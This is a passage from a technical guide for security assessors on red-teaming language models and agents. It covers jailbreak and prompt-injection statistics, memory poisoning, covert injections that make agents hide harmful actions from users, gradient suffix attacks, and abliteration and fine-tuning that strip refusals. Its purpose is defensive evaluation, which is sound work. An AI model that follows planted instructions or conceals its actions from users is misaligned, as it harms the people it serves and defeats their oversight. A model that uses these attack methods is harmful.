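and keep the prompts that lower it, long before the model produces t. The reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used this score together with a classifier's rating of the answer. Their success rates of 98% and 100% therefore assume more access than most chat users have. Hiding the probabilities removes this score but doesn't stop the search, since Franco's attacks used only the returned text.

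Sampling controls change the odds directly. The model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the server converts the scores into probabilities using a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the first token has a 99.9% chance of beginning a refusal and a 0.1% chance of beginning compliance. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds against compliance from 999:1 to about 32:1, which makes compliance about 30 times as likely. Some services also let callers add a fixed amount b to a token's score, which multiplies the token's odds by e^b at a temperature of 1. The model can still refuse a few words later, but an assessor should test the most extreme settings the deployment allows.

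The third feature, prefilling, lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. If the caller supplies the first k tokens, the probability of the rest is

p_θ(y_(k+1), …, y_n | x, y_1, …, y_k) = p_θ(y | x) / p_θ(y_1, …, y_k | x)

Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in a million attempts, and finishes half of the answers it starts. An ordinary user gets the harmful answer once in two million attempts, while a caller who can write the opening of the model's answer gets it half the time. Writing the opening works like asking the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, except that the model can't decline to begin that way.

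Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, distinguishes two forms of prefilling. A partial-turn prefill is an unfinished answer that the model must continue, as in the calculation above. In a full-turn prefill, the caller invents complete earlier answers so that the model appears to have cooperated already. Anthropic considers the partial-turn form more powerful and has not generally offered it to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6.

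Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable to prefilling than other recent Claude models. In the company's automated audit, one model probed another in about 2,900 sessions and a third graded the conversations. On full-turn prefills, Mythos 5 did about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, and worse than Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to continue misbehaviour that someone wrote into its earlier turns. Anthropic does not consider this actively dangerous. The audit scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the probability that an attack succeeds.

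The executive summary of the September 2026 system card for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, does not mention prefilling. An operator who uses any of these models can test prefilling directly by sending conversations with invented earlier turns. Customers can also rewrite the model's side of the conversation if the operator's server accepts whatever history their program sends, but not if the server stores the conversation itself.

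### Results for 2026 models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if both models faced the same attacks. The announcement does not give the number of requests, the attack methods or the number of tries, so the refusal rate does not show how long a determined attacker would need. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch adds that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and carried out new automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether they still work, but only the new attacks can find new weaknesses. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so the model may respond differently to a tester than to an attacker.

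Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 used several methods on similar safeguards and produced very different results. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and none worked. UK AISI's testers took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single requests of this kind. About two days later, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They caution that these were interim results and that the time taken doesn't measure relative robustness. Still, the results show the gap between public jailbreaks and expert effort that Nasr and colleagues warned about.

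In a public competition run by Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak that unlocked most or all tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they had no API access and couldn't go back to an earlier point after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and had up to 400 turns per run. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards.

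For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar robustness against an updated version of this attacker. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and did not get a complete working exploit from it alone. The firm's testers did get four by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and having a less capable model do the critical steps. Anthropic argues that less capable models could probably have produced comparable results unaided. A tester who grades one conversation at a time could miss this method.

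All of these tests concern cyberattacks. Franco's study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and three kinds of attack besides the fixed disguises. In the persuasion attack, an uncensored language model rewrites the request once, adding a justification, and gets no feedback. In the tree search, the attacking model tries several rewordings, keeps the best and develops them for up to three rounds. Franco tested the third method, which refines prompts in a loop, on only some of the requests and not on Fable 5.1. A panel of five judge models reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted those that at least four judged harmful. In the table, one attempt means either a single persuasive rewrite or an entire tree search.

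| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, success per attempt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, success per answered attempt | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success per attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, success per answered attempt | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears when only answered attempts are counted, so the lead came mostly from Fable 5 answering less often. The models differ more under persuasion. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, and a single rewrite worked almost as well against it as a full search. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size.

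This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. On cybersecurity requests, Franco's two attacks together succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded, a weakness that tests using only hacking tasks would miss. OpenAI's 91.5% figure is just as narrow in scope. Rates for one version also don't carry over to the next, and both companies released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

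The choice of judge also affects the results. The strictest of the five judges confirmed 20% of the apparent successes and the most lenient 66.5%. If one vote out of five had been enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 would have ranked as less robust than Fable 5.1, the reverse of their order under Franco's rule. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with something like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a reviewer who reads only the first lines will misjudge them. Successes that the first automatic scorer missed never reached the panel, so the true rates may be higher. Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that surround them in a real product, which would lower the success rates.

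People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have found one, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was real. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, it noted that the field had no agreed framework. The scale is based on how much a technique adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

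An assessor can avoid much of this argument by defining success in terms of the deployment. For the company whose agent issues refunds, a successful attack is a refund that breaks company policy, and a program can check the payment records for that without a judge model. None of the public results above covers this case, because a customer who lies about a lost parcel isn't asking for anything a developer would train a model to refuse. The company has to write its own tests, using its system prompt and refund limits, and give its testers enough attempts to learn from the agent's replies.

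## Testing what planted text can do to an agent

A fraudster who wants money from the refund agent can put instructions in an email that an employee will later ask the agent to summarise, instead of writing to the agent as a customer. This attacker has resource control, but usually can't see the answer or send a follow-up. They also don't have to persuade the model to do anything it was trained to refuse. Sending a payment or deleting a message is often part of the agent's job, so the attacker only has to get the agent to do it at the wrong time or for the wrong person.

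### From planted text to harm

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, write an agent's loop as two equations, where T_u is the user's task, a is an action, o is its result and Exec runs any tool call:

a_(t+1) = π(T_u, a_1, …, a_t, o_1, …, o_t)

o_(t+1) = Exec(a_(t+1))

Here π is how the model chooses an action based on everything in the context. The attacker controls part of one result and has a task of their own, T_m. The injection succeeds if any tool call serves T_m. Every action depends on all earlier results, so the planted text can take effect several steps after the agent reads it.

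Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example with an email assistant:

1. The attacker sends the user a fake marketing email that contains instructions for the agent.
2. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails.
3. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the attacker's email along with the others. The planted text is now in the same context as the user's request.
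4. The model produces a tool call that marks an email about a contract deadline as read, and the software runs it.
5. The assistant gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves out the deadline, and the user misses it.

An injection can fail at any of these steps, so a tester should record where each one failed. If the assistant never opened the email, the tester learns nothing about how the model handles hostile text. For its browser tests, Anthropic therefore selects environments in which the agent always sees the attack. Limits on the agent's permissions work at the fourth step, whatever the model decides. Planted text need not contain an instruction if it includes the trigger for a backdoor that someone has trained into the model.

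### When the agent has a memory

Memory poisoning is an injection that leaves a false or hostile entry in the notes an agent keeps, so its effect outlasts the conversation. Many agents save notes through an ordinary tool call, so T_m can be to save such an entry.

Suppose a fraudster's email leads the refund agent to save a note that a certain account is entitled to refunds without checks. The employee who asked for a summary of the inbox gets a correct one, and the agent pays no refund. A week later, a colleague asks the agent to handle a claim from that account. The software loads the note into the context, and the agent pays. By then someone may have deleted the email, and a filter on incoming mail would not inspect the note. The model may also be more likely to act on the note than on an email, because the note appears among the agent's own records.

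Let w be the probability that the agent saves the note, and r the probability that it loads the note and acts on it in any one later session. If the sessions are independent, the probability of harm within n sessions is

w · [1 − (1 − r)^n]

With made-up values of 1% for w and 10% for r, the probability is 0.1% after one later session and about 0.96% after 30. The attacker sends one email, and the company's normal use of the agent repeats the attempt. After many sessions, r hardly matters, so the company gains most by reducing w or by deleting notes before the agent uses them many times.

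A test that ends with the first conversation would count this attack as a failure. The tester should let the agent finish, remove the planted email, start a new conversation with an ordinary task and check what the agent does. If each employee's agent has a separate memory, the note puts only the email's recipient at risk, but a shared memory exposes the whole company. Planted text can also survive by spreading from one agent to another, and Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 work on such "worms".

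### The public competition of 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a competition with a $40,000 prize pool in which people tried to write injections for 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools such as email or shopping functions, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

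Participants could fill in one part of one outside source, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation so far, knew which tool call they had to cause, and could revise an attack after seeing the agent's response. A real attacker would rarely know this much. But each attempt gave the agent only a single turn, so an attack couldn't build up over a conversation or be stored in the agent's memory for later. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

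An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of this. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the answer. Some scenarios added conditions, such as requiring the answer to mislead the user about what the agent had done. But seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so nothing checked for concealment in those, and two used only the judge model.

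The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look closer when measured by scenario. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13, not counting four scenarios from a trial round.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rate of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the reported 8.5%. The share that passed was 23.7% for Opus 4.5, so its reported 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A company whose agent can make irreversible payments should use the rates of harmful action, because a user who learns about a payment afterwards may not get the money back.

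The rates also depend on which participants attacked which models. Participants chose their own targets, though the organisers hid the models' names, and a few skilled people made a large share of the successful attacks. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the only direct comparison of the two settings, 30% of a set of replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

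That set consisted of 2,679 successful attacks, which Dziemian and colleagues replayed against every model. An attack's success rate depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the weakest in the replay, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing with public attacks can therefore give false reassurance. The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that did not work on any closed model, so a company that replays them against a closed model will probably see none succeed, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

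Many attacks may also be variants of a few ideas. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed exact copies from their counts but not close variants like these. Thousands of injections used to train or test a defence may therefore cover only a few kinds, so an assessor should ask how many distinct templates a test set contains.

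### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues measured concealment separately from success. They call a successful injection overt if the agent's final answer reveals the attacker's task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

where each rate is a share of all test runs. A judge model, GPT-4o, decided which successes were covert, and the researchers checked it against another model and against human labels.

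An agent can hide an attack without intending to deceive. Lee and colleagues examined what the agent did after completing the attacker's task in 2,087 successful injections. In about 71% of the cases where the agent revealed the attack, it had gone straight to its final answer. In about 68% of the cases where it hid the attack, it had first returned to the user's task. Their explanation is that the final answer tends to summarise whatever the agent did last. An agent that changes a password and then stops will mention the password, while one that then adds up the user's March spending will report the total.

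This pattern could have another cause, and roughly three in ten overt cases didn't fit it. Lee and colleagues tested the explanation by writing injections that direct the agent back to the user's task after completing the attacker's. They ran these on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, with 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task. On all four models tested, their attack's covert success rate was 4 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing attack. Adding only the instruction to return to the user's task raised the covert success rate of older attacks by up to 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that the order of actions affects what the user learns. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much less capable than current models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

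Checking the final answer is therefore a poor way to detect an injection. Checking the record of tool calls is more reliable, and in the refund example a program can compare that record with what the employee asked for. Few users will do this by hand, because the logs are long and complicated, as Dziemian and colleagues point out.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can plant more than one text. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. We can check this formula against published results.

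In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that grew out of the competition. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers chose because they worked on several models. One attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The formula predicts

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The table shows the same comparison for other models. The last three rows come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses a larger version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

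| Model | Scenarios | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The prediction is too high in every row. The likely reason is that p varies from one scenario to another. If scenario i has its own rate p_i, the average chance of success within k attempts is

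mean of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − mean of p_i)^k

The two sides are equal only if all the rates are the same or k is 1. Suppose one case in 30 breaks on 6% of attempts and the rest never break. A single attempt then succeeds 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time, which matches the first row. Other combinations would also match, and attacks that fail together because they resemble each other would have a similar effect.

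In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 as an agent that operates a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of the successes came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

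Older results show the same flattening over longer runs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, where the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% within 200, where the formula predicts almost 100%. Since 78.6% equals 11 scenarios out of 14, all 200 attempts probably failed in the other three.

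Putting an average rate into the formula can thus exaggerate how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break. The average can also hide the one scenario that breaks easily, and an attacker who finds it will keep using it. Evaluators should therefore report results for each scenario, giving the success rate for the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

That number may be large even if the attacker writes only one text. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would compromise one agent on average. But the outcomes would be closely correlated, because many of the agents run the same model on the same words. An email may therefore compromise hundreds of agents or none, depending on its quality.

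### Current models, with and without safeguards

The table's benchmark figures for Claude are for models without any protection specific to prompt injection. On the larger version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but it replayed a fixed collection of attacks, none of them written specifically for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two versions, partly because the attacks changed.

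The newest GPT figure here, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a competitor's document, although an outside company built the benchmark. Two cheaper variants of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. OpenAI's own numbers are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that the company's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. All these figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

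Anthropic also tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its injections through a search loop like the one Nasr and colleagues used. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade, the second trained longer and on more varied attacks. The company ran each test with and without probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning switched on.

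| Model | First version, no probes | First version, with probes | Stronger version, no probes | Stronger version, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the first version and much less safe against the second. The probes cut the success rate of a single attempt by more than half for most of the models, but they did far less to stop an attacker who could try repeatedly. Even with probes, the stronger version succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model, so an attacker with 200 chances would nearly always get through.

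Anthropic regards this test as very permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know the victim's setup or could be caught after repeated attempts. This objection is fair for a private system like the refund agent, but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can buy, since an attacker can practise on their own account, with a copy of the same public code, before planting any text.

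The results for Fable 5.1 also show a side effect of a separate safeguard against misuse. When a classifier suspects that a request involves a cyberattack, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to inject. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful injection. Fable 5.1 might still have failed against some of the other attacks, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Testers have to attack the complete product, because a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the weakness that the safeguard introduced.

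Anthropic's best results are for agents that use a web browser. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested agents in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic then switched on "auto mode", which adds a second classifier. The first checks what the model reads, and the second blocks dangerous tool calls. No attempt succeeded against Opus 5, and about one in 1,300 did against Opus 4.8. These results may overstate how well the safeguards work. According to the later Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If it did the same in the earlier test, nobody had adapted the attacks to auto mode.

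Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. In the same summary, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a company that switches to it should rerun its own tests.

### Demonstrations and criminal use

In July 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE* (veganmosfet, 2026) demonstrated an injection against two coding agents, Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher asked each agent to summarise a code repository. Both read a short introductory file in it, then downloaded and ran untrusted code without inspecting it properly. Anyone who can make a coding agent run their code can usually do whatever the agent's user can do on that machine.

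The agents were in a mode that lets them run commands without asking for approval. A user who had to approve each command would have had a chance to stop the attack. By September, Anthropic had made auto mode, which adds two further checks, the default in Claude Code. No success rate was reported for the demonstration, so it can't be compared with the tests above, but it does show that this kind of attack can work on a real product, outside a simulation, when the user's request is harmless. Dziemian and colleagues cite several earlier demonstrations from 2024 and 2025 against products in use.

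Demonstrations and competitions show what criminals could do, but not how often they do it. Establishing criminal use would require evidence that a victim's agent took a harmful action, along with the planted text that caused it. This evidence is easy to lose because a user who doesn't notice a covert attack won't report it, and the attacker can remove the text from a web page once it has worked. To be able to investigate, a company therefore needs to keep the tool results its agent read and a record of the actions it took. If the agent has a memory, the company also needs a record of which document led to each saved note.

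## Estimating what an attacker gains from the weights

Customers and email senders see at most what a system produces. An attacker who has the weights of the target, or of a similar model, can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help an attack, and the resulting prompt may also work on a company's live agent. The attacker can also change the weights of their copy to remove its refusals.

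### What gradients add to the search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to choose which prompts to try. The attacker adds a suffix v, a short string of tokens, to a request and picks a target text t, such as the opening of a compliant answer. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attacks of this type, gives the quantity to minimise as

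L(v) = −Σ_i log p_θ(t_i | c(v), t_1, …, t_(i−1))

Here c(v) is the whole context, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix. For a target of n tokens, L is n times the logarithm of the perplexity, which an API customer can compute from returned probabilities. But the customer learns L only for prompts they send, and there are about 10^106 possible 20-token suffixes in the gpt-oss vocabulary.

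With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every possible change of a single token, about four million of them in this case. If e is the vector of the current token and e′ the vector of a replacement, the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ ∇_e L · (e′ − e)

This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. So the algorithm runs the model on a sample of promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. Sending that many similar requests to a hosted service would be expensive and conspicuous, which is another reason to run the search on a private copy.

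A low loss makes the target opening likely, but the model may still refuse a sentence later or produce something useless. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG worked on gpt-oss-20b. It also reports that scoring answers by their opening words consistently overstated the attack's success compared with using a judge model to score their meaning. An assessor should therefore ask how a gradient attack was scored.

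Gradient attack algorithms have improved since 2025, when Nasr and colleagues considered such attacks unreliable. The agents in *Claudini* started from 33 published methods, wrote variants and tested them without human help. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method succeeded on 48% of 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the best new one on 80%.

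In another experiment, the agents developed an algorithm on three unrelated models with about 7 billion weights each. The researchers then ran it on the 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm made the model output the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. A defence that withstood the original GCG therefore needs to be tested again. The algorithm used MetaSecAlign's own weights to find the suffixes, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished suffix works on other models.

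### Whether attacks transfer to closed models

An attacker without the target's weights can search on an open model and send the result to the target. An attack transfers if it also works there. Three experiments from 2026 give very different answers about how often this happens:

- *TAO-Attack* (2026) replayed suffixes from Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, on older closed models.
- *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised injections for agents on Qwen3-4B and replayed those that had worked.
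- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) ran an evolutionary search against gpt-oss-120b, without gradients, and replayed the 40 conversations that had received the highest harm score.

| Attack | Target | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix from Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% |
| GCG suffix from Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2 | 0% |
| GCG injection from Qwen3-4B | Other Qwen3 models | About 22–36% |
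| GCG injection from Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% or 7.7%, depending on the type of suffix |
| GCG injection from Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Conversation from gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Conversation from gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Conversation from gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

Suffixes found by gradient search now seem to transfer mainly within a model family. The high success rates in recent papers often come from attacks on older models. For example, *SALSA* (2026) trained a suffix generator that succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo in 99% of cases, with 100 tries per case. *TAO-Attack*'s improved search raised the success rate on the same model from 30% to 82%, but reached only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% on Gemini 2.

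Readable conversations transferred much better, but the 70% figure counts all answers that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm. Only 17.5% of the attacks on GPT-5 got the full score. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also guided the search, so some attacks may have exploited biases in its scoring. Still, the results show that a model can resist transferred suffixes and be vulnerable to other attacks developed on open weights. All these targets are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates for current models may differ.

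The transferred conversations contained invented earlier answers in which the model appeared to cooperate. When *ContextualJailbreak* put the same content into a single user message, the average share of answers with the full harm score across four open models fell from 90% to 29%. An operator that keeps the conversation history on its own server therefore blocks the stronger form of this attack.

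How well attacks transfer between two models also depends on which one they were developed on. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on three other open models 46% to 72% of the time, while attacks developed on those models worked on gpt-oss-120b only 2% to 24% of the time. A tester using open models as stand-ins for a closed model should therefore include the most robust one available, not just the cheapest.

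Attacks may transfer because different models represent prompts in similar ways. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of harmful prompts in pairs of models. Within a model family, more similar pairs had higher transfer rates (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so an attacker can't use this measure to choose a good stand-in from a different family.

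Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from a reference model. This cut the success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%. But attackers who had the defended model's weights and could alter its input vectors directly still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models tested. The defence is therefore more useful for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public.

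### Learning about a model through its API

An attacker can also use queries to learn about a hosted model. In the last step of the computation, the model multiplies its final internal state h by a matrix W to get a score for every token:

z = W h

In gpt-oss-120b, z has 201,088 entries but h has only 2,880, so all possible score vectors lie in a space of at most 2,880 dimensions. Someone who collects more than 2,880 complete score vectors can measure that dimension and so learn the model's width. They can also recover W, but only up to a change of coordinates, because W h = (W S)(S⁻¹ h) for any invertible matrix S.

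Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the width and output layer of commercial models, but nothing deeper. In a model like gpt-oss-120b, the output layer holds about 0.5% of the weights, so an attacker who recovered it still couldn't compute gradients through the rest of the network. The method needs token scores, or controls that let the caller infer them, so a chat user who sees only text can't apply it directly.

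An attacker can imitate a model using only the text it produces. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Model Leeching, in which an attacker queries a model systematically about a chosen task and trains another model on the answers. The new model copies some of the target's behaviour, but the attacker does not obtain the target's weights.

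An imitation can also make attacks transfer better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained an open model on a target's answers to harmless prompts only. Attacks developed on the trained model then worked better on the target. A hosted model that refuses every harmful request can therefore still help an attacker build a better stand-in. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting the number of queries and detecting unusual patterns to counter attackers who adapt in this way. These measures slow the collection of answers but can't limit how much the attacker practises on the imitation afterwards.

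An attacker who steals the weights file can compute exact gradients for the hosted model. They can also alter their copy and run it without the provider's filters and monitoring. The provider can replace the model in its service but can't recall the copy. From the time of the theft, an assessor should treat the model as if its weights were public.

### Why a small change removes refusals

Unlike a jailbreak, a change to θ can remove refusals for every input at once. The change can be small because safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place and adds a tendency to decline. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) points out that an attacker who removes this tendency recovers capabilities the model already had.

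Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews evidence that in many chat models refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. This refusal direction, r, is roughly the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. Abliteration is a weight edit that removes it. For a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited version is

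W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

Because rᵀW′ = 0, the edited matrix W′ can no longer add anything along r. Later layers no longer receive the signal that would have led to a refusal, while most other behaviour stays the same. The edit requires a few hundred prompts and one GPU, with no training run.

A suffix can have a similar effect, but only on the input it is attached to. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes transferred better the further they pushed the internal state away from the refusal direction.

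Researchers disagree about whether one direction explains refusal in all models, and some expected abliteration to fail on newer ones. Young tested this by editing an older and a newer model from each of five pairs and counting refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After edits that removed refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a method that optimises the edit for each matrix, the range was from 26 points below to 34 above, so newer models were not always harder to edit. Young limited each search to 100 trials and ran the second method only once per model, so a patient attacker might remove more refusals than Young did.

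Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers achieves the same result. A small number of examples can be enough because each one trains the model to answer instead of declining, and the weights already contain the knowledge needed for the answers.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine types of tampering, trying 40 configurations of each attack. They gave the answers a harm score from 0 to 1 based on willingness, detail and persuasiveness. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by no more than 10%. The most effective attack raised the harm score above 0.74 for every model. Without the 10% limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but were much less capable. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test fell from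 59% to 18%.

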